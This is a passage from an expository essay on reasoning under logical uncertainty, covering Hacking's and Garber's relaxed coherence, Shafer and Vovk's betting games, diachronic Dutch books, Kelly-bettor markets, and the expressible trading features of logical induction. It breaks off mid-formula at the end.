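Gaifman and Marc Snir knew that their 1982 framework has this problem. They proposed calling probabilities definable if a formula defines them for simple sentences about observations, since those values fix all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these simple sentences contain hardly any arithmetic, which defeats the purpose of having a richer language.

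Their own solution drops both assumptions and uses provability in place of truth. A sentence must have probability 1 if Peano arithmetic proves it. If Peano arithmetic proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. Some probabilities that satisfy these conditions are computable in the limit, which means that for each sentence, a program can produce an endless series of guesses that approaches the sentence's probability.

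The construction starts with the theorems accepted, then goes through all the sentences in order. It accepts each sentence unless those already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the denial. The resulting set is complete and consistent, and a reasoner can give probability 1 to everything in it and 0 to everything else. No program can carry out these steps directly, because it can't always determine that no refutation exists. It can, however, accept a sentence provisionally and go back if it finds a refutation, and it changes its decision on any given sentence only finitely many times.

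New evidence cannot change the beliefs of a reasoner that assigns only 0 or 1 to sentences, so Mercier and colleagues average several such assignments, each built from different starting assumptions about the observable world. For some sentences, the average lies between 0 and 1, and evidence can change it.

They also prove that no such probabilities are easier to compute than this. For example, no program can make guesses that approach each probability from below, which would be useful because each guess would be a guaranteed minimum. A minimum for "not φ" also gives a maximum for φ, since the two probabilities add up to 1. Running the program on both sentences would therefore give lower and upper bounds that converge on the probability of φ. That would make the probability computable, which the rounding argument rules out.

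The reasoner never knows how far her current guess is from the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. For finite beings, Mercier and colleagues write, "a miss here is as good as a mile." They object to the lack of any guarantee about how fast the error shrinks, not to long-run guarantees as such. Statisticians also rely on results about ever larger samples, but they usually know something about how fast their error shrinks.

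This is a fair warning about any theory whose prices become coherent only in the limit, including the one Garrabrant and his co-authors propose. They make a similar point with a program that takes a number as input. Its output for the input 7 can't be both 0 and 1, but a reasoner could price both possibilities at $1 until she runs the program, then correct herself, and still be coherent in the limit. They therefore also want prices to be approximately coherent before the limit. Once the reasoner realises that the two outputs exclude each other, her prices for them should add up to no more than $1, even if she can't run the program yet.

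### Relaxing coherence to what the reasoner knows

Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a middle ground between logical omniscience and total ignorance of how sentences are related. Hacking had looked for one in 1967 by replacing logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone if she doesn't know that it is false. She has to give a sentence probability 1 only if she knows it is true, and the addition rule applies to two sentences only if she knows they can't both be true.

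He used "know" in a demanding sense. A person may know *p*, know that *p* implies *q*, and know how to draw the conclusion, yet not know *q* because she has never put the two facts together. Otherwise, someone who knew the axioms and the rules of logic would count as knowing every theorem and so be logically omniscient.

Under Hacking's rules, a reasoner who hasn't computed the digit of π can price "it is a 7" at 10 cents. Hacking adjusted the Dutch book test accordingly, so that the opponent can't know more than the reasoner about either logic or the world. This excludes a trader who has computed the digit.

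Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), objects that this requirement is too weak. If the reasoner hasn't noticed that her prices are incoherent, neither has any permitted opponent, so she passes the test. Suppose she prices "the digit is a 7" at 60 cents and "the digit is odd" at 50 cents. A trader who sells her a share of the first and buys a share of the second gains at least 10 cents whatever the digit is. She knows that 7 is odd, but if she hasn't connected this with her prices, she still passes under Hacking's rules.

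Garber objects instead that tying coherence to knowledge leaves little of the mathematics of probability in place. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the laws until the reasoner finds a proof doesn't settle what her prices should be before then. Under Hacking's rules, a reasoner who hasn't computed the digit may price "it is a 7" at 10 cents or at 99 cents.

### Treating entailment as a separate fact

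Garber's own proposal came from a puzzle about science that Clark Glymour had raised in 1980. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity on the grounds that it explained the drift. On the usual account, evidence supports a theory if learning it would make the theory more probable. But the drift was already certain, so learning about it again could not make Einstein's theory more probable.

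Garber answers that the theory gained its support from the discovery that it entailed the drift. A logically omniscient scientist could never make this discovery, because she would see everything a theory entails as soon as she thought of it. Assuming omniscience therefore causes trouble even for reasoning about planets, where it had seemed a harmless simplification.

To make room for such discoveries, Garber gives up the idea of one ideal language for all of science. He compares probability theory to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem. One of these can be "A entails B", which the calculator treats as a single unit. The possible cases are all the ways of making the units true or false. In some of these cases "A entails B" is false, even if A does entail B, so a reasoner can doubt it without being open to a Dutch book over those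 cases.

Garber adds one condition to give "entails" some of its usual meaning. Any case where A and "A entails B" are true but B is false must have probability 0. He proves that a reasoner can meet this condition and still be uncertain about every entailment, except that "A entails B" must have probability 0 when A is a tautology and B is a contradiction.

For the digit of π, let A be the axioms that the calculation uses and B be "the digit is a 7". If the reasoner is certain of A and prices B at 10 cents, Garber's condition lets her price "A entails B" at anything up to 10 cents. Once she calculates the digit and finds a 7, she becomes certain that A entails B, and her price for B rises to $1.

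His account can also represent a case like Einstein's. In Garber's numerical example, the evidence is already certain. The theory and the claim that it entails the evidence each have probability 0.4, and the probability that both are true is 0.3. When the scientist discovers the entailment, the theory's probability rises to 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75. Other starting numbers would leave the theory's probability unchanged or lower it, and Garber accepts that the historical cases need checking one by one.

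Eells thinks Garber asks too much of a reasoner in one respect and too little in another. She must still be certain of every tautology that "and", "or" and "not" can build from her units, including ones far too long for anyone to recognise. Yet she may doubt "everything that is F is F", because its structure lies inside a single unit. Letting the calculator analyse more kinds of structure does not solve the problem, since any language contains some logical truths that are very hard to see and leaves out some easy ones. Garber's rules also treat doubt about the 87,653rd digit of π in the same way as doubt about the first, provided that each entailment is a unit.

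Eells concludes that whether a rational person should see a logical fact depends on how complex it is. She should see the simple ones but can be excused for missing the hard ones. Alternatively, rationality may come in degrees, according to how much complexity she can handle. Eells did not work out a measure of complexity.

### Limiting the opponents

Garrabrant and his co-authors also set a limit based on difficulty, but they apply it to the traders. In their shorter account, they credit Hacking and Eells with calling for a weaker Dutch book test, and propose allowing only betting strategies that a program can compute in a reasonable time. Reasonable here means that the time to produce the order for day *n* grows at most as a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Whether the reasoner notices her mistakes doesn't matter. A program can quickly check whether "the digit is a 7" costs more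 than "the digit is odd", so a permitted trader can profit from that mistake.

A time limit alone, though, doesn't stop traders from profiting from her price for the 87,653rd digit. One trader's entire program could be to buy one share of "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and another's could be to sell one. One of them is certain to make money, even though neither computes anything.

The limit begins to matter when the betting goes on forever, because no program can store infinitely many answers. Suppose that on day *n* the traders can bet on whether digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7. On day 100 the position is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, which is easy to write down, but no known method finds the digit there in any reasonable time. If about a tenth of these digits are 7s, a reasoner who prices every share at 99 cents will lose heavily to a trader who sells one each day. At 10 cents, neither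 buying nor selling every day brings a steady profit. Hacking's and Garber's rules allow both prices, but repeated betting can distinguish them, provided that the test ignores a lucky 90-cent gain on a single digit and counts only winnings that keep growing.

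## Betting repeatedly against changing prices

Betting over many days can expose prices that are coherent but wrong. Jean Ville turned this idea into a test of probabilities in a 1939 book, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a general theory of probability on it in their 2001 and 2019 books. Shafer describes the basic test as a game with three players, Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality, who move in turn and see each other's moves.

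Each day Forecaster names a price *p* for a share that pays $1 if some event happens, such as rain that day. Skeptic buys *s* shares at that price, where a negative *s* means that he sells. Reality then reveals *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each share costs *p* and pays *y*, so Skeptic's capital after day *n* is

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

In the terms of the market theory, Forecaster is the reasoner and Skeptic is a trader who starts with $1. Forecaster doesn't need a view about the whole sequence of days in advance. She can set each price however she likes after seeing what has happened so far.

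### Never risking more than the first dollar

Skeptic must bet so that his capital can't fall below zero, whatever Reality does. If he buys and the event doesn't happen, he loses *p* on each share, so with capital K he can buy at most K/*p* shares. If he sells and the event happens, he loses 1 − *p* on each share, so he can sell at most K/(1 − *p*). At a price of 50 cents, a Skeptic with $1 can buy or sell up to two shares.

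Without this rule, Skeptic could make money from perfect forecasts. Suppose Forecaster prices heads at 50 cents on every toss of a fair coin. Skeptic buys two shares and gains or loses $1. If he loses, he buys four shares on the next toss, then eight, and so on. The first head recovers all his losses and puts him $1 ahead. But after ten tails in a row he is down $1,023 and can continue only by borrowing.

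The rule makes large winnings evidence against the forecasts. Suppose the forecasts are right, so that each event has probability *p* given everything that has happened. Each share is then worth, on average, what it costs, and Skeptic's capital averages $1 however cleverly he bets. Because the capital is never negative, it can't often be large. If it had more than a 1% chance of finishing at $100 or above, those cases alone would push the average over $1. Ville proved that the same limit applies to the chance of ever reaching $100 along the way, since Skeptic could stop betting as soon as he got there.

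So if Skeptic becomes rich, either he has been very lucky or the forecasts were bad. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, treats the capital as paper money that measures how far the outcomes have falsified the forecasts. He borrows a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. If Skeptic multiplies his starting capital by more than 10, that counts as strong evidence against Forecaster, and more than 100 counts as decisive.

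*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) adds rules for reporting Skeptic's results. Skeptic must report his final capital, even if he had more earlier. If he makes several separate attempts against the same forecaster, he must report their combined result, not just the successes. But he may decide as he goes whether to continue.

Ville's limit allows for stopping at any moment, but ordinary statistical tests don't. Someone who can choose when to stop an ordinary test has more chances to get an impressive result by luck. Shafer gives the example of Joseph Rhine's experiments on extrasensory perception, in which the laboratory stopped testing each subject once the success rate looked significant.

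### Seventy events out of a hundred

Suppose Forecaster prices every event at 50 cents, and 70 out of 100 events happen. Before the first one, Skeptic adopts the policy of buying 0.8 shares for each dollar he has. With $1, he spends 40 cents. If the event happens, his shares pay 80 cents and he has $1.40. If it doesn't, he has 60 cents. Each event that happens therefore multiplies his capital by 1.4, and each one that fails multiplies it by 0.6. The order doesn't matter, and at the end he has

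1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰ ≈ $3,700.

If 50 cents had been the right price each time, the chance of ever reaching this much would have been at most 1 in 3,700.

The same policy loses heavily against good forecasts. If only 50 of the events had happened, Skeptic would have finished with about a sixtieth of a cent, and he makes a profit only if at least 61 happen. A single outcome proves little in either direction, because at a price of 50 cents he can at most double his money, and only by risking all of it.

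The multipliers 1.4 and 0.6 are 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5. So Skeptic's final capital is the probability that someone who always forecast 0.7 would have given the whole sequence of outcomes, divided by the probability that Forecaster gave it. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. Shafer shows that if Forecaster's prices come from a single probability distribution, every permitted strategy corresponds to a rival distribution in this way. Multiplying the final capital that the strategy would reach on each possible sequence by Forecaster's probability for that sequence gives numbers that are never negative and add up to Skeptic's average capital, which is 1. These numbers are therefore probabilities themselves.

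### The law of large numbers as a betting strategy

In that example, Skeptic had to guess correctly that the prices were too low. He has a strategy that doesn't require this guess, according to the game-theoretic law of large numbers. The strategy never risks more than the first dollar, and it makes his capital grow without limit unless the gap between the frequency of the events and their average price shrinks to zero. *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (Nomura, Yamagata and Fujiwara, 2026) states the law for a constant price, and Shafer describes a version for changing prices.

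To see how such a strategy can work, start with a Skeptic who thinks the prices are too low. Each day he buys ε shares for each dollar of capital, where ε is a small number. The day's result multiplies his capital by 1 + ε(*y* − *p*). The natural logarithm of 1 + *x* is at least *x* − *x*² whenever *x* lies between −½ and ½. So if ε is at most ½, then after *n* days

ln Kₙ ≥ ε[(y₁ − p₁) + … + (yₙ − pₙ)] − ε²n.

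If the frequency of the events exceeds their average price by δ, the sum in the square brackets is δ*n*, and the right-hand side equals ε(δ − ε)*n*, which grows in proportion to *n* as long as ε is smaller than δ. With δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.05, Skeptic has at least *e*¹⁰ dollars (about $22,000) after 4,000 days. If the prices are too high, he can do the same by selling.

Skeptic doesn't know the size or direction of the error, so he divides his dollar among infinitely many accounts before he starts. He puts 25 cents in each of the first two accounts, buying with ε = ½ in one and selling with ε = ½ in the other. He puts 12.5 cents in each of the next two and uses ε = ¼, and he halves both the amount and ε for each later pair. No account can fall below zero, so a loss in one never uses up the winnings of another. If the frequency keeps exceeding the average price by some fixed amount, however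 small, some buying account has a small enough ε to profit. To keep his winnings, Skeptic sets $1 aside whenever an account's betting money passes $2, and goes on betting with the rest.

Shafer, Vovk and Takemura (2009) note in *Lévy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability* that many of these games meet a condition under which the combined capital of infinitely many such accounts is the capital of a permitted strategy.

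The argument does not assume that chance decides the outcomes. Reality sees each bet before it moves, so it can make Skeptic lose every day by withholding the event when he buys and producing it when he sells. But if it does, the law implies that the frequency of the events will approach the average price.

Forecasts can be right on average and still be bad. Suppose it rains every second day and Forecaster prices rain at 50 cents every day. The average price matches the frequency of rain, but if Skeptic has spotted the pattern, he can buy 0.8 shares per dollar of his capital on wet days and sell as many on dry ones. His capital then grows by 40% a day, turning $1 into more than $800 in 20 days. Whether forecasts hold up against betting therefore depends on which strategies Skeptic may use. Forecaster can also use a strategy's known rules to set prices at which it can't make money, which Shafer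 and Vovk call defensive forecasting.

Vovk points out that nobody can apply an infinite version of the test in practice, because no finite record shows whether the capital will grow forever. Garrabrant and colleagues' definition of exploitation for logical induction also depends on what happens over infinitely many days.

### A Dutch book across two days

So far Forecaster has been free to change her prices however she likes. Many philosophers and statisticians think that if she learns A and nothing else, her new price for B should be her old price for "A and B" divided by her old price for A. This ratio is called the conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), and changing prices to match it is called conditioning.

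Suppose a newspaper is about to publish a poll. You price "the poll favours Adams" at 50 cents and "the poll favours Adams and Adams will win" at 40 cents. If the poll favours Adams, conditioning requires you to price "Adams will win" at 40/50 of a dollar, or 80 cents.

In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis (1999) defends conditioning with a Dutch book whose trades are spread over time. He wrote the argument in 1972 as a course handout. He thought it was already well known but could not find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with Lewis's permission, giving him full credit.

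Suppose you plan to price "Adams will win" at only 60 cents if the poll favours him. Before the poll appears, a trader sells you one share of "the poll favours Adams and Adams will win" for 40 cents and buys 0.6 of a share of "the poll favours Adams" from you for 30 cents. The trader has 10 cents left.

If the poll goes against Adams, all these shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 10 cents. If it favours him, the 0.6 of a share pays 60 cents, which the trader uses to buy a share of "Adams will win" from you at your new price. If Adams then wins, that share pays the $1 that the trader owes you on the share sold earlier. If he loses, neither share pays anything, so the trader keeps the 10 cents either way.

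If you had planned to charge more than 80 cents, the trader would have made the opposite trades. In general, if *q* is the price you plan for B after learning A, the original trades gain P(A and B) − *q*P(A), which is zero only if *q* is the conditional probability. Philosophers call this a *diachronic* Dutch book because some of the trades have to wait for later prices. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott 2008) gives an example with three wagers that together cost the bettor 2 cents whatever happens. The third can't be made at the same time as the first two.

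The argument also needs a converse showing that conditioning protects you. Shafer provides one by showing how to copy a later trade with earlier ones. A trader who intends to buy a share of B from you after you learn A could instead buy a share of "A and B" beforehand and sell P(B|A) shares of A. The purchase costs exactly what the sale brings in, and together the two trades gain or lose exactly what the later trade would have. So if you condition, traders can get nothing at your later prices that they couldn't already get at your earlier ones.

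### Changing your mind without a plan

The trader needs to know your plan before the poll comes out. If you had charged 90 cents for "Adams will win" instead of 60, the same trades would have left the trader 20 cents short. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* objects that a person who chooses her new prices when the evidence arrives, without having committed to a rule, is not open to a Dutch book, whichever prices she chooses.

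Defenders can reply that the argument is about plans. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) considers a case where you know you will learn exactly one item from a list of mutually exclusive possibilities that covers every case, and you plan your prices after each one. It states that the plan is rational only if those prices match your conditional probabilities given each item that you think has some chance of being true.

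The argument depends on this assumption about the list, as Gallow (2019) emphasises in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*. Suppose the newspaper might lose the poll before publishing it. If the poll favoured Adams but you never hear about it, you may not drop your price for "Adams will win" to 60 cents, so the trader can't count on buying a share at that price. If Adams then wins, the trader loses 30 cents.

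Vovk (2024) raises a more basic problem in *The diachronic Bayesian*, that a real forecaster never learns just one listed fact. A national weather service may publish only a probability of rain for each day, but by the next morning it has learned whether it rained and has also received data from weather stations around the world. A forecaster with limited computing power may also get new results from information she already had. Vovk connects this with Hacking's complaint that the rule of conditioning ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. Lewis himself accepted that people should sometimes revise their beliefs after a conceptual discovery.

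Vovk proves that once unlisted information is possible, Lewis's kind of test doesn't constrain how one day's forecasts relate to the next. He assumes that the forecasts never give probability 0 to anything that could happen. Any sequence of such forecasts could have come from conditioning within some larger system of beliefs, so a bettor can't gain from the changes without risking a loss.

In the election, you might have thought there was a small chance that the poll would favour Adams and that you would hear the same day that he was ill. After you heard both, 60 cents could be the right price, even though 80 cents was the right average over all the ways the poll could favour him. A trader who expected 80 cents couldn't have ruled out a price of 60.

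To remedy this, he gives up looking for a sure gain and tests the changing forecasts as Skeptic does, with limited starting capital. Skeptic now buys shares at today's prices and sells them at tomorrow's, before anyone knows how the events will turn out. If the price for rain on Saturday rises from 50 cents on Monday to 60 cents on Tuesday, he makes 10 cents per share. Vovk's *Logic of subjective probability* compares this to futures contracts, whose holders receive or pay the change in price each time the market revises it.

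Vovk shows that Skeptic's profit in this game comes from ordinary bets on the next outcome and from bets on the gap between Forecaster's new prices and those that conditioning would have given. There is no gap if she conditions, and gaps that Skeptic can't predict give him no steady profit. But if her price after a favourable poll is nearly always lower than the conditional probability, he can profit from the difference repeatedly.

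Vovk's test is better than Lewis's for a reasoner who is still working things out. She may have good reason to change a price after finishing a long calculation, even though no listed event has occurred. Vovk's test allows this, and penalises her only if a trader could have predicted which way her prices would move.

### Letting the traders set the price

So far, Forecaster has set the prices. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market where the traders' orders determine the prices. Each trader has some wealth and a degree of belief in the event. The market price is the one at which buyers want to buy as many shares as sellers want to sell.

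They assume every trader follows the Kelly rule, which chooses the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. A trader who maximised expected wealth would stake everything on any favourable bet and, after enough of them, almost certainly go broke. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a Kelly bettor who isn't certain of the outcome always keeps some money back.

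A Kelly bettor with degree of belief *p*, facing a lower price *m*, spends the fraction

(*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

of her wealth on shares. If the price is higher than her degree of belief, she sells shares instead and puts the fraction (*m* − *p*)/*m* at risk. In both cases, her wealth is multiplied by *p*/*m* if the event happens and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*) if it doesn't. The Skeptic who won $3,700 was betting like this with a degree of belief of 0.7. At a price of 50 cents, the formula tells him to spend 0.4 of his wealth, which buys 0.8 shares per dollar.

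The market price follows from these multipliers. Let the traders' wealths *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on add up to 1. Trading only moves money around, so their wealths must still add up to 1 after the event happens. Each trader then has *wᵢpᵢ*/*m*, and setting the total equal to 1 gives

*m* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

The price is therefore the average of the traders' degrees of belief, weighted by their wealth.

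Suppose Ann and Ben have 50 cents each. Ann's degree of belief in the event is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.4, so the price is 60 cents. Ann spends half her wealth, 25 cents, to buy five-twelfths of a share from Ben.

| Outcome | Ann's wealth | Ben's wealth | Next price if beliefs stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| event happens | 66⅔ cents | 33⅓ cents | 66⅔ cents |
| event doesn't happen | 25 cents | 75 cents | 50 cents |

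Bayes' rule gives the same numbers for an observer who thinks that either Ann or Ben has the right probability and initially considers the two equally likely to be right. If the event happens, the observer's probability that Ann is right becomes 0.5 × 0.8/0.6, or two-thirds, which is Ann's new share of the wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting always changes each trader's share of the wealth exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probability that the trader is right. The market price therefore updates after each outcome, even if Ann and Ben never change their minds.

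They illustrated this with a simulation of 100 traders who started with equal wealth and random, fixed degrees of belief. The event had a true probability of 0.5 in each of 150 rounds, and the market price closely followed the observed frequency. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened 10 times, the richest traders had degrees of belief near two-thirds.

### How far the market can fall behind its best trader

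The simulation had a fixed true probability, but the main guarantee doesn't need one. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure errors by logarithmic loss. If the market gave probability *r* to the outcome that occurred, it loses ln(1/*r*) for that round. A price of 90 cents for an event that happens costs about 0.1, while a price of 10 cents costs about 2.3. Let L be the market's total loss and Lᵢ the total loss that trader *i* would have had from using her own degrees of belief as prices. For every sequence of outcomes,

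L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/*wᵢ*),

where *wᵢ* is her starting share of the wealth.

Multiplying together the trader's gains and losses over all the rounds gives her final wealth, *wᵢe*^(L − Lᵢ). This is at most 1, because nobody can own more than all the money in the market, and taking logarithms proves the bound.

With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. For comparison, pricing everything at 50 cents for seven rounds gives a loss of about 4.9. The bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so the average shortfall over a million rounds is tiny. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes and the traders change their beliefs from round to round.

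The guarantee only compares the market with its own traders. If they all forecast badly, the price will be bad too. A good trader who starts with little wealth may take a long time to influence the price, which is why the bound is larger when *wᵢ* is small.

The result also depends on how the traders behave. In the model, they ignore their own effect on the price and don't treat the price as evidence of what others know. Beygelzimer and colleagues also consider cautious traders who bet only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. Such a trader bets the same amount as a full Kelly bettor whose degree of belief lies between the trader's own and the market price. In a simulation with 100 traders who bet a fifth of the full amount, the price stayed volatile and depended more on recent outcomes than on older ones.

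### Bets that settle late or never

In most of these games, Skeptic learns the result of each bet before he makes the next one, so he can adjust the size of his bets to his capital. The Kelly bettors' wealth can also change after every round for the same reason. Bets on mathematics can take much longer to settle, because a theorem may have no short proof.

Bets tie up money. A Skeptic who starts with $1 and buys a tenth of a share in a different sentence every day, at 50 cents a share, has spent everything after 20 days. He may be right about all 20 sentences, but he can't afford to buy any more until some of them are settled.

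Delay also weakens the law of large numbers. Vovk considers someone who makes a series of decisions, each time choosing the option with the lowest expected loss according to the forecasts. A decision costs between 0 and 1, depending on the next *K* outcomes. Vovk compares her total loss with the loss from any other way of deciding. Over *N* decisions, she does worse by less than

2√(*KN* ln(1/ε)),

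unless Skeptic can multiply his capital by at least 1/ε.

With 10,000 decisions and ε = 0.01, Skeptic would have to turn $1 into $100. If each decision depends only on the next outcome, the limit is about 430, or 0.043 per decision. If each depends on the next 1,000 outcomes, the limit is about 13,600, which is no use to her because the total loss from 10,000 decisions can't exceed 10,000. Vovk also proves that no other proof could lower the limit much.

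When results arrive late, bets can overlap by depending on the same outcome. In Vovk's extreme example, every decision is a guess about the same final day, which has a 0.4 probability of rain. Guessing "dry" each time is the best policy, but there is a 0.4 chance that every guess is wrong. Ten thousand guesses about one day are no better as a test than a single guess. Bets on mathematics can overlap in the same way, since a market may contain thousands of sentences equivalent to Goldbach's conjecture.

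Skeptic could try to avoid the wait by trading shares back to Forecaster, as in Vovk's game with changing forecasts, but he would have to trade at her prices. If she keeps the price of a false sentence at 90 cents, Skeptic sells her a share for 90 cents and can only buy it back for 90 cents, so he makes nothing.

If Ann and Ben bet on a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, Reality never reveals *y*. The money they have staked stays tied up forever, and the bet never gives the market evidence about which of them to trust.

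## How trading strategies are built from prices

Ann and Ben could place their orders before they knew the price. The Kelly rule determines how many shares each would buy or sell at 40 cents, 60 cents or any other price, so each could submit a formula that takes the price as input. Traders in the theory of Garrabrant and colleagues always work this way. Each day a trader supplies a formula, the reasoner sets the day's prices, and the formula turns those prices into an order.

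These formulas can use only a few ingredients, which are enough to express slightly softened versions of rules such as "buy if the price is below 50 cents", but not the exact rules.

### Features and their ingredients

A *feature* is a continuous function that takes a history of price lists and returns a number. "Continuous" means that small enough changes in the prices make only a small change in the result. A feature must also depend only on the lists up to some fixed day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the number of that day the feature's *rank*.

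The simplest features return a single price. The *price feature* for a sentence φ on day 6 takes any price history and returns P₆(φ), and its rank is 6. A feature can also combine several prices, as in

max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)).

This feature is the amount by which φ's price on day 6 exceeds ψ's price on day 7, or zero if it doesn't. If the prices are 0.5 and 0.2, it returns 0.3. Its rank is 7 because nobody can compute it before day 7.

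A feature has a value for every possible price history, including histories the market never produces. The reasoner needs these values because it receives the formula before choosing the day's prices, and it has to work out what the trader would order at any list of prices it is considering.

Most features have no finite description. For every real number there is a feature that always returns that number, and there are more real numbers than finite texts. A trader has to write its features down, so the theory restricts it to *expressible features*, which are those that a finite formula can state using only these ingredients:

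- the price of any sentence on any day;
- rational numbers, which are fractions of whole numbers;
- addition and multiplication;
- the maximum of two quantities;
- the "safe reciprocal" 1/max(1, *x*).

The ordinary reciprocal 1/*x* has no value at 0 and grows without limit as *x* falls towards 0. The safe version treats any *x* below 1 as if it were 1. It turns 4 into 0.25, and both 0.1 and −3 into 1. The result is always above 0 and at most 1.

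Each ingredient is continuous, and combining them in these ways preserves continuity, so every formula a trader can write is continuous. If the prices are rational numbers, the result is too, and a computer can calculate it exactly.

### Subtraction, limits and division

The list leaves out many familiar operations because a trader can build them from the others.

| Operation | How to build it | Example |
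|---|---|---|
| *x* − *y* | *x* + (−1) × *y* | 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.3 |
| min(*x*, *y*) | −max(−*x*, −*y*) | 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.4 |
| absolute value of *x* | max(*x*, −*x*) | −0.3 gives 0.3 |
| clip(*x*) | max(0, min(1, *x*)) | 1.2 gives 1, and −0.2 gives 0 |

The last operation leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone and moves any other number to the nearer end of that range.

Division needs more care. In the poll example, a trader might want a conditional probability, which is the price of "the poll favours Adams and Adams will win" divided by the price of "the poll favours Adams". No continuous formula gives this ratio for all prices, because the second price can fall to zero. But a trader can divide *x* by *y* whenever *y* is at least some fixed positive number *e*, by using

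(*x*/*e*) × 1/max(1, *y*/*e*).

If *e* is 0.2 and the prices are the original 40 and 50 cents, then *x*/*e* is 2, *y*/*e* is 2.5, and the formula gives the correct ratio, 0.8. When *y* is below 0.2, the formula divides by 0.2 instead of by *y*. At prices of 8 and 10 cents it gives 0.4, although the true ratio is still 0.8. A trader that relies on the ratio should therefore stop trading when *y* falls below 0.2.

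Ann's Kelly bets run into the same difficulty. If her wealth is *w*, her degree of belief is *p* and the price is *m*, she orders

*w*(*p* − *m*)/(*m*(1 − *m*))

shares, where a negative number means that she sells. As the price approaches zero, her order grows without limit, so no feature can match it at every price. But if she replaces *m*(1 − *m*) with 0.0099 whenever it is smaller than that, and treats *w* and *p* as fixed rational numbers, she has an expressible formula. It agrees with the Kelly rule at every price from 1 cent to 99 cents.

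The safe reciprocal can also limit the size of an order. If the order involves *s* shares in total, counting both purchases and sales, the trader can multiply every quantity by 1/max(1, *s*). This shrinks an order for seven shares to one share in total and leaves an order for 0.6 of a share unchanged.

### Buying below 50 cents

Suppose a trader wants to buy one share of φ whenever it costs less than 50 cents. The obvious rule orders one share at 49.99 cents and none at 50 cents. It jumps, so it isn't a feature. The trader can replace the jump with a slope 10 cents wide and order

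clip((0.5 − Pₙ(φ))/0.1)

shares on day *n*. Dividing by 0.1 is just multiplying by 10, so this needs no reciprocal.

| Price of φ | (0.5 − price)/0.1 | Shares bought |
|---|---|---|
| 38 cents | 1.2 | 1 |
| 45 cents | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 52 cents | −0.2 | 0 |

To test whether *x* is greater than *y*, a trader chooses a positive width *d* and computes clip((*x* − *y*)/*d*). The result is 0 when *x* is at most *y*, then rises linearly, reaching 1 when *x* exceeds *y* by *d*. Garrabrant and colleagues call this a continuous threshold indicator. It has no false positives, since it is above zero only when *x* is greater than *y*.

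The drawback is that the trader gains little from small bargains. At 49 cents, it buys only a tenth of a share under the formula above, but it would buy a whole share if the width were 1 cent. The width can change from day to day, for example to 1/*n* on day *n*, but it can never be zero.

Thresholds can also be combined using equivalents of "and", "or" and "not". The smaller of two threshold values shows how far both conditions hold, the larger shows how far at least one does, and subtracting a value from 1 reverses the condition. To test whether a price lies between 40 and 60 cents, with slopes 5 cents wide, a trader takes the smaller of "above 40 cents" and "below 60 cents". At a price of 42 cents these give 0.4 and 1, so the combined test gives 0.4. At 50 cents both give 1, so the combined test also gives 1.

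### What the formulas can't do

Continuity rules out every sharp step, and with it any test of exact equality. A rule that buys a share only if φ and ψ have exactly the same price would order one share when both cost 60 cents and none when one of them costs a millionth of a cent more. A trader can test instead whether the prices are close, with

max(0, 1 − *g*/*d*),

where *g* is the absolute value of the difference between them. If *d* is 1 cent and the prices are 60 and 60.4 cents, this gives 0.6.

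A trader also can't use prices from the future. The formula for day *n* may contain only features of rank *n* or less, so on day 7 it can use P₇(φ) but not P₈(φ). Without this rule, a trader could look up tomorrow's prices, buy shares that will rise, and sell them at a profit every time. A trader can still use the current day's prices, which it needs in order to respond to mistakes the reasoner is making now.

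According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the exact list of ingredients is somewhat arbitrary. They need the formulas to be continuous, short enough to write in polynomial time, and rich enough to identify many kinds of mispricing.

The formulas must be continuous because the reasoner has to find prices that hold up against them, and a formula with a jump can leave it with no suitable price. The paper describes a continuous trader as one that can see prices only to a finite precision. This is a useful approximation, but the trader may still respond slightly to a tiny price change. With the 10-cent slope, moving the price by a tenth of a cent changes the order by at most a hundredth of a share.

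The limit on length rules out some strategies that are easy to describe in words. On day *n*, a formula can compare every pair among *n* sentences, since there are only *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. But it can't have a separate term for every group of those sentences, because there are 2ⁿ groups, which is more than 10³⁰ on day 100.

The formulas are still very flexible. Addition, multiplication and rational numbers are enough to approximate any continuous function of finitely many prices as closely as you like, by a theorem of Karl Weierstrass and its later extensions. But the approximation may be too long to write in the time available, and it may never be exactly zero where the strategy requires it. A formula in one price that uses only addition and multiplication is a polynomial, and a polynomial that is zero over a whole range of prices is zero everywhere. Without the maximum, then, no trader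 could buy φ below 50 cents and make no trades in it above 50 cents.

### Turning quantities into trades

A feature gives a number of shares, and a trade also needs a payment. The theory writes

φ − Pₙ(φ)

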